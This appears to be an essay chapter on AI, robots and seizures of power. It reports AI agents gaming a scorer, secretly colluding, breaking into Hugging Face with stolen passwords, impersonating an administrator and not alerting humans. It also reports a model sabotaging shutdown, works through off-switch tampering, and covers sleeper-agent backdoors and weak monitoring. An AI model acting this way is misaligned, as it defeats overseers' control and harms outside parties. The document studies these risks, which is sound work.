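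Pathak, who sells humanoids, was asked about AI seizing control of armed robots. He told Euronews that an AI trying to destroy humanity would use drones or nuclear weapons rather than send 100,000 humanoids, according to Investor.bg, a Bulgarian business site. He has an interest in calming people down, but I think he is right, because humanoids would be a slow and expensive way to kill everybody.

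A dictator, by contrast, usually wants the city's people alive and obedient. He needs forces that can check papers, guard the television station, detain a particular journalist and keep a lasting, visible presence on street corners. He might well want 100,000 humanoids for that. Pathak has also said that many wars would end before they started if the American military could show it had 100,000 working robots. The same display could end protests before they started, and protesters have no robot army to deter the ruler in return.

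### Holding a city

Whether the human shape matters depends on what the ruler needs done. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with a tracked bomb-disposal robot controlled by an officer. In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots, none of them humanoid. Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, expects cost and technical limits to keep favouring simpler wheeled machines. Politis notes in *Robot Soldiers?* that legs and hands are mainly an advantage indoors.

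| | Does well | Does badly | People still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | Watching, frightening or killing people outdoors | Searching cellars, making arrests, staying in the air | Crews to charge and arm them, and often pilots |
| Surveillance | Finding organisers before a crowd gathers | Using force | Analysts, and police to make arrests |
| Humanoids | Potentially, searching flats and guarding buildings | Most of this, as of late 2026 | Technicians, and whoever gives the orders |

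Cameras and software already do part of the surveillance work that once required people. In 1989 the Stasi, the East German secret police, had about 91,000 employees and at least 170,000 informers, or roughly one for every sixty inhabitants. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines six AI systems, including number-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a police data platform in China, and finds features that help authoritarian control in democracies as well as autocracies. One is that users don't properly follow the rules meant to keep people in charge of the systems. An officer who approves every name on the computer's list could refuse in theory, but a ruler has little reason to fear that he will.

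Even so, the Stasi knew a great deal about the Leipzig protests and could not stop them. Information helps a ruler only if somebody acts on it. In a city with excellent cameras, plenty of drones and unreliable police, a ruler could kill people more easily than arrest them. That would be a serious drawback for him while he needed the residents to work, but less of one if robots had taken their jobs.

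An American military manual from 2006 suggested that holding hostile territory takes at least 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For a city of a million, that's 20,000 people. If each works 40 hours a week, about 4,800 are on duty at any moment. About 6,300 robots could keep the same number on duty if each ran for six hours and then charged for two.

At Pathak's target price of $20,000 per robot, the fleet would cost roughly $127 million, far less than a year's pay for 20,000 police officers in a rich country. Foundation leases a Phantom for $100,000 a year, according to Investor.bg, and at that rate the fleet would cost about $630 million annually. The calculation holds only if a robot can do a police officer's job, which nobody has demonstrated.

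### What a ruler would still depend on

Those 6,300 robots would need repairs. If one technician on duty can look after twenty of them, the ruler needs about 1,300 technicians to cover every hour of the week. He also needs people to run the power stations and deliver spare parts, some of which may come from a country that disapproves of him. He would still depend on perhaps a few thousand people who could refuse, instead of 20,000.

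Technicians who maintain a ruler's robots would be less able to stop a massacre than soldiers are. A soldier who refuses to shoot prevents a death immediately, while robots with charged batteries could attack a crowd long before a repair strike disabled them. Repairing a robot is also easier on the conscience than shooting someone, because the technician doesn't see what the robot does later and can tell himself that it will direct traffic. Technicians would have more power in a crisis that lasted months, unless robots could also do the repairs.

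Robots can also have security flaws. In September 2025, researchers described a weakness in several Unitree models that could let an attacker take over one robot and then use it to take over others nearby. Makers can fix a particular flaw, but in an army of identical machines, any new flaw would affect every robot. Residents might try to jam the robots' radio links, which would work best against robots controlled from a distance. In Ukraine, jamming has already pushed drones towards choosing targets and firing on their own, according to The Independent (Uganda) (2026). A ruler who expected jamming would therefore have a reason to remove people from those decisions altogether.

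The ruler would also have to worry about a coup by his own forces. Dictators have usually feared their generals more than their citizens, and many have protected themselves by dividing their forces. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria built armed forces alongside the regular army so that each could block a coup by the other. If a ruler relied on a single robot army, whoever ran it could quickly depose him. Musk worried about losing his "robot army" to his shareholders, and the stakes would be higher for a dictator.

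So the ruler would probably divide the robots among rival agencies. He would then need the agreement of several people again, and they might fall out with one another. This would give ordinary citizens some protection, though less than they had in Leipzig, because the heads of three security agencies are much easier to bribe than thousands of conscripts and less likely to have relatives among the protesters.

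### Divided control and hidden loyalties

A democracy could deliberately divide control of its robots. They could be built to use force in a city only after a minister, a judge and a local official had each approved the order with a separate key. In the model, requiring five independent approvals has the same effect as having five human commanders. Armies already use something similar for nuclear weapons, which no single officer is supposed to be able to launch. But if the keys are hard to use, robots may arrive too late to stop armed attackers. Governments will therefore be tempted to add an emergency override, which a governor planning to stay in office would try to use first.

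Keys also don't help if the software ignores them. *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one disloyal company can't corrupt them all. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) applies the idea to countries, suggesting that democracies spread data centres and the essential parts of chip-making among themselves. Using several suppliers is a good defence against a plot inside one company, but not against a president who controls the whole army.

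*AI-Enabled Coups* also calls for auditors to check AI systems for secret loyalties. Early experiments show that this can work but is difficult. In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model with a secret aim. Three teams found it, and the one that failed could use the model but not inspect its inner workings or training data.

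A company with something to hide would presumably want its customers in the fourth team's position. The three successful teams also knew they were looking for something, and nobody had spent years learning how to fool them.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare this problem with checking nuclear missiles. A 1987 treaty banned one type of Soviet missile but allowed another that looked the same from outside, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming from the warheads. No comparable instrument exists for AI. Researchers are learning to trace how a model reaches its answers, but their methods aren't yet conclusive enough for experts to generally accept the results. Even a perfect test would have to be repeated after every software update, because an update could change whom a robot obeys.

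### Machines that refuse

Developers could also build refusal into the machines. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a constitution describing how its AI model, Claude, should behave. Anthropic writes that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed "many hands", including soldiers and officials, and that AI could make those people unnecessary. The company asks Claude to think of itself as one of these hands and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic itself gives the order, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

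This directly answers the argument about refusal, but only for some machines. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general models, not to every specialised one, and other companies can train theirs differently. A customer who dislikes the refusals can also use another company's models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its systems in weapons that kill without any human decision, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company. Marcus reports that the Pentagon replied that it wanted the AI only for "lawful purposes" and was not trying to build such weapons.

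A promise to obey only lawful orders would be of limited use against the governor, who could declare an emergency, find a friendly judge and make it lawful to clear the square. Anthropic's constitution instead uses a test of legitimacy, which includes whether someone gained power by a fair process and whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account. That is a better test, but people argue bitterly about who is legitimate in almost every disputed election.

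A ruler could also deceive a robot about what it is doing. After the failed coup in Turkey in 2016, many conscripts said their officers had told them they were on an exercise. A ruler could similarly order a robot to guard a door without telling it that the people behind it are arrested judges. If he has a copy of the model itself, he can also retrain it. According to Investor.bg, Meta released its Llama 2 model in 2023 for anyone to download and modify, and within days users published versions without its safeguards.

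Human officers have occasionally saved their armies by disobeying orders, but machines may also disobey in ways that start a war. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which AI models, all since replaced by newer ones, played military decision-makers in simulated crises. Some disobeyed their supervisor and launched nuclear strikes.

If the refusals did work perfectly, every robot might refuse together at the right moment, which human armies have rarely managed. But the robots would also refuse together if they were wrong. For example, a confused robot might mistake an elected government trying to retake its own parliament from plotters for the plotters themselves. If officials can overrule the robots, the governor will overrule them too, but if nobody can, the machines or the company that trained them will ultimately decide who governs.

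When Claude refuses an order, Anthropic asks it to do so openly, without lying, sabotaging anything or resisting being switched off. Claude would then resemble a soldier who puts down his rifle, rather than the tank crews who went over to Yeltsin's side in Moscow in 1991. A ruler could still switch it off and install something more obedient, but he would need engineers and time, and people could find out what he was planning in the meantime. Delay mattered in Leipzig in 1989, when party leaders let a protest march pass while waiting for Berlin to call back.

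## Could the machines rule in their own right?

A robot soldier that refuses to fire on a crowd is acting on its own judgement rather than its owner's wishes. Its independence is reassuring only while that judgement is good, and films usually assume it isn't. The machines in these films want to dominate humans, act as one people, have powerful metal bodies and attack openly on a single day. Real machines could take control without several of these features, so each feature needs to be assessed separately.

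### Why would a machine want power?

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks such films confuse intelligence with ambition. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he describes intelligence as the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, and points out that it doesn't supply the goal. People have both intelligence and a taste for power because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. A machine designed by engineers needn't have that taste, and Pinker knows of no law that turns clever systems into "ruthless conquistadors".

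*Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), by Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that animals evolved the drive to survive and dominate because they needed it, while machines have no such history. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has also given the example of orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary and show little interest in ruling one another.

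This is a good answer to Radius, the robot in *R.U.R.* who wants to be master over people. It is less helpful for the AI system in the port, which held on to the cranes only because it needed them to keep the cargo moving.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro generalised that kind of case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). A robot built only to win at chess would have reason to resist being switched off, because it can't win games while off, and to get hold of more computers. Omohundro expected it to break into other people's machines unless its designers took special precautions. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom called such aims instrumental goals, meaning that they help with almost any other aim. He agrees with Pinker that intelligence doesn't come with a particular goal, but concludes that nobody can count on a clever machine to be kind.

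Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, puts the point in one line: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Suppose a robot's only aim is to fetch coffee, and somebody may switch it off on the way. Call the chance of that p. The robot could disable its switch first, but there is a chance d that someone will notice and stop it. If it succeeds with probability s when nobody stops it, then:

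chance of coffee if it leaves the switch alone = (1 − p) × s

chance of coffee if it disables the switch = (1 − d) × s

Suppose a robot sent to fetch coffee has a 5 per cent chance of being switched off before it finishes, a 1 per cent chance of being caught and stopped if it disables its off switch, and a 99 per cent chance of getting the coffee if it stays on. It succeeds 94 per cent of the time if it leaves the switch alone and 98 per cent if it disables it. A program that picks the better plan will disable the switch, without any hatred, pride or fear of death. If the chance of being caught rises to 20 per cent, tampering lowers its chance of success to 79 per cent, so it leaves the switch alone. Switching the robot off more often gives it more reason to tamper, unless its owners also get better at catching it.

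LeCun told Russell in a 2019 online debate that nobody would be stupid enough to give a powerful machine such a bare goal without adding safeguards. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell compares such safeguards to tax law, which governments have been writing for thousands of years without closing all the loopholes.

Russell prefers to make the machine unsure of what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), he and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel showed how this could help. For example, a household robot might be deciding whether to throw out some old papers. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that its owner would gain 10 points and a 30 per cent chance that she would lose 20. Acting at once is worth 1 point on average. If it waits and lets her switch it off when she objects, the average is 7, so it has a reason to keep the switch working. But a robot that was certain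 it was right would gain nothing by waiting, and if it thought she sometimes made mistakes, it would expect to do better by ignoring her. The result is a design idea and doesn't describe today's large AI models, which don't choose their actions by a calculation like this.

Experiments on real models are harder to interpret. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model was solving maths problems on a computer that was about to shut it down. It sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 when instructed to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), found that another model stopped resisting once they told it clearly that the shutdown took priority over the task. They concluded that it had been confused about which instruction mattered more. Palisade later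 found models that still interfered despite clearer instructions. Much more capable models have since replaced both o3 and the model that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested.

Pinker's point about evolution also fits language models less well than it fits chess programs. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, much of it by and about people who wanted to survive and get ahead. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes an imagined system that picks up a wish to survive in this way. Training on writing about ambition doesn't necessarily make a model ambitious, but it does shape the model.

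Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question. They think access to resources and continued operation could become useful to a system, depending on its aims and the limits on it, but deny that every capable AI must seek power. A chatbot that answers one question and stops, for example, has little use for more resources. An autonomous system could become dangerous by seeking power only if it had a lasting aim, could plan towards it and had overseers who couldn't reliably stop it.

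### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, those conditions occurred together during a test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, to work on a collection of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, an unrelated company that hosts AI models and data. At OpenAI's invitation, investigators from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent six days at the company.

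*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated began to communicate. Some of their exercises were impossible by mistake. An agent stuck on one of these discovered that it could leave messages for other agents by creating folders in a shared software store. Within about five days, roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

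The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the exercises. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed an automated scorer would check their records and disqualify cheats, so they spent most of their effort finding ways to fool it. When one agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet, about 700 joined the break-in, many hoping to find out how the scorer worked.

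OpenAI wasn't using a scorer of that kind. The agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

The investigators had an AI system read the records of 100 agents that joined around the busiest time and list each agent's apparent motives. An agent could have several.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
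| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these results closely, so the exact numbers may be wrong. None of the motives is a wish for power over people. But 66 of the agents apparently sought passwords or computing infrastructure, the kind of thing Omohundro predicted a machine would seek as a means to other goals.

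The attack is also evidence against another of Pinker's arguments. He thinks a machine clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to understand what its makers meant. Many of these agents did understand, but that didn't prevent the attack. One noted that its user had authorised it to attack only the target in the exercise. Another admitted that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." No agent in the records alerted a human. Only three to six seem to have considered it, and one of the reasons for not doing so was that reporting the problem wasn't their task.

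People disagree about how much blame belongs to the machines. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists some mitigating factors: a hacking test suggests hacking, OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards for the test, and the test environment may have been badly built. The post was published before the investigators' findings, which corrected its assumption that the agents wanted the answers, but its main argument still holds. An AI that does harm while trying to complete its assigned task is exactly what many researchers had been warning about.

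Security experts mostly saw a company that had neglected basic precautions. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* takes a position between the two camps. It argues that known methods of control would have prevented this attack but won't be enough for more capable agents without further investment. If that is right, the July attack is as much evidence about OpenAI's supervision as about its models. It is still relevant to the fear of a takeover, because weak supervision is one of the things a takeover would need.

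### Did the agents act as one people?

In some ways they did. Agents divided the attack into "lanes" and gave one another assignments. One, which called itself PHASEONE plus a label OpenAI has redacted, sent about a tenth of the assignments on the message board while it was active. It had inherited its plans from the notes of an agent with less time left, so the aim outlasted the agent that started with it.

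Most surprisingly, some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercise so that others could learn something, sometimes after a good deal of pressure. One hesitated because it had plenty of time left, but concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It had already seen the answer to its exercise and expected the scorer to fail it anyway.

An animal with a survival instinct would be unlikely to reason like that. The agents seem to have valued staying in operation only as a means to other goals, as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect. It is harder to explain why they helped others with different exercises when this gave them no advantage. The investigators found almost no agents that took help without giving any. Many were copies of the same model or similar ones, so they may simply have been inclined to respond to requests for help in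 the same way. They also understood one another's very short messages surprisingly well.

But the agents did not act as one. They quarrelled, duplicated work and made confident predictions that other agents quickly disproved. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the group whether it could email a real researcher for access to some data, and dropped the idea when an agent vetoed it as manipulation of a person outside the test.

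Such refusals were rare. Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. Copies of one model may all make the same moral choice, so a thousand of them may provide little more protection than one, as with robot soldiers under a single control system.

Descriptions of the agents can make them sound more human than the evidence supports. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeat a description of secret AI "civilizations" that investigated "their own mortality". The agents did study why their software environments sometimes crashed and restarted, but according to Wijk and colleagues, they did so because they hoped a restart would load an easier version of the exercise or wipe the record of their cheating.

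In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) objects even to the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism, meaning that it ascribes human motives to something that may lack them. He still takes the incidents seriously. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that a METR employee who hadn't worked on the investigation said on X that OpenAI had "a complex mini-society of AIs". That seems a fair description of how the agents organised themselves, and it doesn't imply that they had feelings about it.

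### Taking over without bodies

The agents attacked Hugging Face using stolen passwords and a computer that another company was renting, so they didn't need physical bodies. Programs can sometimes get people to act for them, too. Moody describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents invented human identities to manipulate people. In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over an old German wiki and impersonated its administrator, using his name with one letter replaced by an identical-looking Cyrillic one.

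Machines therefore do not need humanoid robots to do serious unauthorised things. Ruling is harder than breaking in, though. A lasting takeover would need somebody to repair the power lines and replace broken computers, and in 2026 that work required people. The machines could pay, deceive or threaten them, or use them without their ever learning whom they were working for. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, staff at companies run by AI carry out its instructions all day, knowing that robots could do the work if the law allowed it. Capable robots would make the machines less dependent on such people, so humanoids matter more for keeping power than for gaining it.

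### Would there be a day of attack?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave a reason why something like the machine revolts in films might happen. A system too weak to defeat people could behave well until it was strong enough, and then turn on them. He called this a "treacherous turn". The possibility makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring, because a system waiting for its chance would look the same as a safe one.

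The July agents, by contrast, were reckless from the start, and put far more work into fooling automated checks than into hiding from people. About 7 per cent of the records contained small tests in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The investigators might have missed more sophisticated deception, since they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the material.

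Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human preferences and is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals are in control, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military. Such a takeover could happen without an announcement, and people might discover it only when they tried to change something, as the characters do in Asimov's story about the Machines.

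The podcast 80,000 Hours, summarising Christiano's lectures, says that the July attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, except that the agents neither saw humans as obstacles nor aimed to take over completely. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) gives her personal view that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a takeover. She helped investigate it and has seen more of the records than almost anyone. But nobody knows how to measure that distance, and the missing ambition could account for most of what remains.

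The step from defeating a scorer to acting against a person could also be small. The agents worked for days to defeat the scorer because they thought it was keeping them from passing. If they had thought a person was doing so, they might have tried to defeat the person. The vetoed email suggests that some would have hesitated, but the fake identities in the other incidents suggest that others would not have. The investigation did not cover whether the July agents would have done anything worse, so the records don't settle the question.

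### Stories as evidence

In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for over two decades, criticised people who discuss it by citing films such as *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* almost as historical cases. A storyteller has to choose what the machines look like and what they do next, even where a forecaster could say "I don't know". Each added detail makes the story less likely to come true, even though it also makes the story easier to picture.

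If each of the four assumptions in the film version independently had an even chance of being right, all four would be right only about 6 per cent of the time. But people who dismiss the danger can show that the whole film is unlikely without showing much about the simpler claim that machines could escape human control, which may need only one of the four assumptions, or none. Yudkowsky also noted that people who start from a film and then adjust for realism tend to stay too close to the film.

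In *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, lists myths about AI. It argues that people should worry about AI being very competent at something they don't want, rather than about it turning evil or conscious. It compares this to people flooding a valley for a hydroelectric dam, who harm the ants there without hating them. The institute also calls robots a distraction, because a dangerous AI would need only an internet connection, and cites heat-seeking missiles to rebut the claim that machines can't have goals. Most of this has held up well. However, the list also calls it a myth that superintelligence is only years away and says it is "at least decades" away, which Christiano and many other researchers no longer believe.

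The roboticist Rodney Brooks listed seven common errors in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). One is to assume that a machine that does something well can do everything a person with that skill could do. An agent that breaks into a company's servers doesn't necessarily know how to run the company. Another is the Hollywood scenario, in which one invention changes suddenly while the rest of the world stays the same. Brooks argued that people would meet mildly troublesome machines long before dangerous ones, and would have time to adapt.

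The events of summer 2026 partly support Brooks. The trouble came gradually and with plenty of warnings, but people also have to recognise a warning and do enough about it. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 26 June some of them gained full control of the shared software store, and on 4 July they used it so heavily that it broke down. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and replaced the store with a clean copy. It approved a restart on 7 July, and the following day the agents were leaving each other messages again.

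Films can also lead people to dismiss a danger because it resembles a film. DT Next's *Loss of control* is by a columnist who met Nate Soares, one of Yudkowsky's co-authors, in May 2026 and decided not to write about his warnings, partly because doing so seemed like scaremongering. The columnist reconsidered after the summer's attacks. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) remarks that if somebody had posted the same events as a story, readers would have dismissed it as "too on the nose". Critch and Tsimerman wrote their own scenarios because people may privately find the danger plausible and still feel foolish raising it.

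A scenario's resemblance to *The Terminator* is therefore not evidence for or against it. It is more useful to ask what each step of the scenario requires and whether anyone has seen that step happen.

### Robots with the vote

In Critch and Tsimerman's story about robot citizens, nearly everybody dies, though there is no hatred and no plan to take over. Humanoid robots become common from 2027 and soon make up about 2 per cent of the human-shaped figures in big cities. They are patient listeners who keep secrets, so people make friends with them. By 2028 or 2029, many people think robots are being treated as a slave race. Many of the robots argue for this view because their makers trained them to. Some countries grant robots legal rights, and a few ban people from owning the cleverest ones.

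AI also enters politics, at first through human politicians who come close to promising to follow its advice. This works well, and some countries let AI systems stand for election. In 2030, unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons. They soon outnumber people as both customers and voters. Farmland earns more from solar panels than from wheat, so food runs short. People protest, but they no longer have the votes or the money to change anything. The machines kill those who turn violent, and most of the others starve.

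The story's dates are already wrong, since humanoids would have to become about 2,000 times as common as they were in late 2026 to reach 2 per cent. But the story would work just as well in 2060, and it could work without humanoids if countries gave legal rights to software. The human shape matters mainly because it helps people see the machines as friends.

People have to make a whole series of decisions for this to happen:

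1. Companies train robots to plead for their own rights.
2. Courts or parliaments make robots legal persons.
3. They also give robots the vote and let them hold office.
4. They set no limit on how many new voters a factory can produce.
5. Governments let the market decide whether land grows food, even when people are going hungry.

The step from legal rights to voting is much larger than the story makes it seem. Companies have been legal persons for centuries, and can own property and go to court. But they don't vote, with a few exceptions such as the City of London, where businesses appoint some of the voters.

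If robots could vote, their numbers would cause trouble even sooner. In a town with 40,000 human voters, somebody who registered 40,001 robots could win every election. At $13,500 each, the price of a basic Unitree G1, the robots would cost about $540 million, and copies of a program would be far cheaper. If the robots voted as their maker had trained them to, the maker would rule the town through them, regardless of their legal status.

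Refusing robots the vote would be an easy decision if they felt nothing. If they could suffer, it would deny a say to beings with interests of their own. But a country could protect them from cruelty without giving every copy a vote, as it already protects children who can't vote. The story's voters lose power because nobody separates the question of protection from the question of voting before the robots become a majority.

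### People as cattle

Harari, who compared AI to immigrants, doesn't expect metal robots in the streets either. He told ČT24 in October 2026 that humanity would lose a battle over bureaucracy. In his view, people dominate other animals because banks, laws and states let millions of strangers cooperate. He expects AI to take over these systems and make them too complicated for anyone to follow. "We are the cows of the future," he said. A cow knows that people exist but not that money does, so it can't understand the sale that decides its life.

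Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI has an advantage in office work because no human banker can remember every transaction the bank has ever made. IsraelInfo's Russian-language report *Юваль Ной Харари* quotes him as saying that people were born in the forest and AI was born in the office. He also fears what he calls collective dementia, in which people are kept alive and comfortable by machines but lose all grasp of what is happening around them.

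Some of the comparison is persuasive. If an AI system refuses someone a mortgage for reasons that neither the customer nor the bank can follow, the customer can't argue against the decision. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that even the systems' owners could lose control in a similar way. But most people don't understand finance now, as IsraelInfo's reporter points out when she writes that many already feel like cows. They don't understand aircraft engines either, yet an aviation authority can still ground a plane.

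Even the world champion can't beat a phone at chess, but people still write the rules, run the tournaments and ban players who consult a phone during a game. Harari is therefore wrong to say that people have lost control of chess, a comparison he uses when he predicts that they will lose control of finance.

Finance has already had a small trial of this. On 6 May 2010, with computers doing much of the trading, American share prices fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within the hour. Regulators took months to work out what had happened, but they still made exchanges pause trading in any share whose price moves too fast. The rule works even when nobody understands the trades, because exchanges obey it and somebody still has the authority to enforce it.

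Unlike cows, which never had authority over finance and didn't set up the stock exchange, people would have to give their authority away. Banks would have to let AI lend and trade without anyone able to overrule it, regulators would have to approve financial products they couldn't explain, and courts would have to enforce contracts no human could read. Each decision might look sensible on its own, especially to a bank whose competitors had already made it. Harari doesn't think the outcome is inevitable. He told ČT24 that governments could still forbid AI to pose as a human, or to develop its own successors without human oversight.

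## What have governments done about it?

Governments were writing about humanlike machines long before Harari urged them to act. Most of their rules concern robots that hurt someone by accident or come from a rival country, and very few cover a person who lawfully controls thousands of robots that work as intended.

### Frankenstein in a resolution

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose rules on who pays when a robot causes damage. The request, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, opens with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Karel Čapek. Parliament also applied Asimov's laws to the people who design, make and operate robots, on the grounds that nobody could convert the laws into machine code. That reason is weaker now that developers write rules for robots' AI models in ordinary language, although the models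 don't always follow them.

All three versions of the fear appear in the resolution. The Parliament wrote that AI might one day surpass human intellect, and that people must always have control over intelligent machines. It warned that robotics could lead to "a high concentration of wealth and influence in the hands of a minority". It also asked the Commission to study whether social security systems would remain viable as robots spread. But its detailed requests were mostly about insurance, compensation and a register of advanced robots.

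The Parliament's best-known request was that the Commission consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", legally responsible for making good any damage they caused. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction. They also pointed out that a company can be a legal person because people represent and direct it, which would not be true of a robot that was a person in its own right.

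I think the practical objection is stronger. Suppose a robot with its own legal status and a fund of €100,000 breaks a pipe and floods a hospital, causing €2 million of damage. If the hospital could claim only against the robot, it would recover 5 per cent of its loss, and the company that trained the robot and sent it there would owe nothing. The Parliament had partly recognised this problem, writing that the law should not limit compensation merely because a machine did the damage. Yet the same list of options included limited liability for owners who paid into a fund.

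The Commission did not take up the idea, and in October 2020 the Parliament stated that AI systems have no legal personality. In 2022 Idaho passed a law against recognising AI as a person, and Utah did so in 2024. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, announced in October 2017 that it had made a humanoid robot called Sophia a citizen, but it never explained what rights the robot had.

Electronic personhood would not have protected people from any of the three versions of the fear. It might have helped people who wanted to rule through machines, because an owner could have blamed the robot. It would also have been an early step towards robots voting, as they do in Critch and Tsimerman's story.

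### Riots in 2035 and soldiers with Asimov's laws

In December 2025, Europol, the EU's police agency, published a report on robots and drones. It warned that criminals have begun to use these machines to commit crimes from a distance, and that police forces can do little to counter this on a large scale (summarised in Riehle, 2026, *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*).

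The report also includes fictional scenarios set in 2035. One resembles the robots' early history in *R.U.R.*, when workers smash them. In it, a care robot gives a patient the wrong medicine, a national scandal follows, and populists call on the government to "put people first". Stevens (2025), in *EU police warn of looming 'Robocop-style dystopia' within decade*, quotes the report's description of "bot-bashing", which ranges from graffiti to arson.

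Europol's scenarios were fictional, but some readers took them as spending proposals. A satirical column in The American Conservative claimed that Europol had called for massive investment in "robo freezer guns", which come from one of the scenarios. A Europol spokesman said the scenarios were meant to help people make better decisions now. Denis Niezgoda, an executive at Locus Robotics, told the *Telegraph* that technical and regulatory barriers made the more extreme ones unrealistic by 2035. Niezgoda, whose company sells robots, also doubted that they would eliminate work.

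The riots in this scenario happen because people have lost leverage. Europol has no say over wages or ownership, so it treats the unrest as a police problem. But officers who guard the robots would be taking the owners' side in a dispute over who benefits from the robots.

Europol also worries that Europe will depend on foreign companies for robots and their software. Riehle notes that police forces already lack independence from their suppliers. This dependence becomes a problem of rule through machines if a foreign supplier can still give the robots orders.

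In July 2025, three writers in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper, warned about humanoid soldiers. According to Dang's *China's military mouthpiece warns of 'moral pitfalls' of humanoid fighters*, they wrote that widespread use could lead to "indiscriminate killings and accidental deaths", followed by legal charges and moral condemnation. They added that armed humanoids "clearly violate" Asimov's First Law. Red Hot Cyber's *China calls for ethical and legal review of military humanoid robots* (2025) presented this as a demand from China, which is too strong because the newspaper did not say where the three writers worked.

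The newspaper has also published more enthusiastic articles. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters describes one from the same month, possibly the same article, which argued that humanoids could move from supporting troops to doing the main fighting. It discussed letting them fire on living targets that a person had verified. In August 2026, two days after the World Humanoid Robot Games ended, *PLA Daily* urged researchers to move new technology from laboratories to military training grounds faster. Baptista found no evidence that China has deployed an armed humanoid with an operational unit.

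The warning in *PLA Daily* is about robots that kill the wrong people and the blame that would follow. This partly overlaps with the fear of rule by machines, because a robot that fires without authority is out of control. The warning doesn't cover a robot that kills exactly the people its commander chose.

### Making the machines safe

The EU's main law on robots is its 2023 Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027. It covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and forbids them to act beyond their "defined task and movement space". *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) examines how this and other laws in the EU, Britain and the United States would apply to AI with a body.

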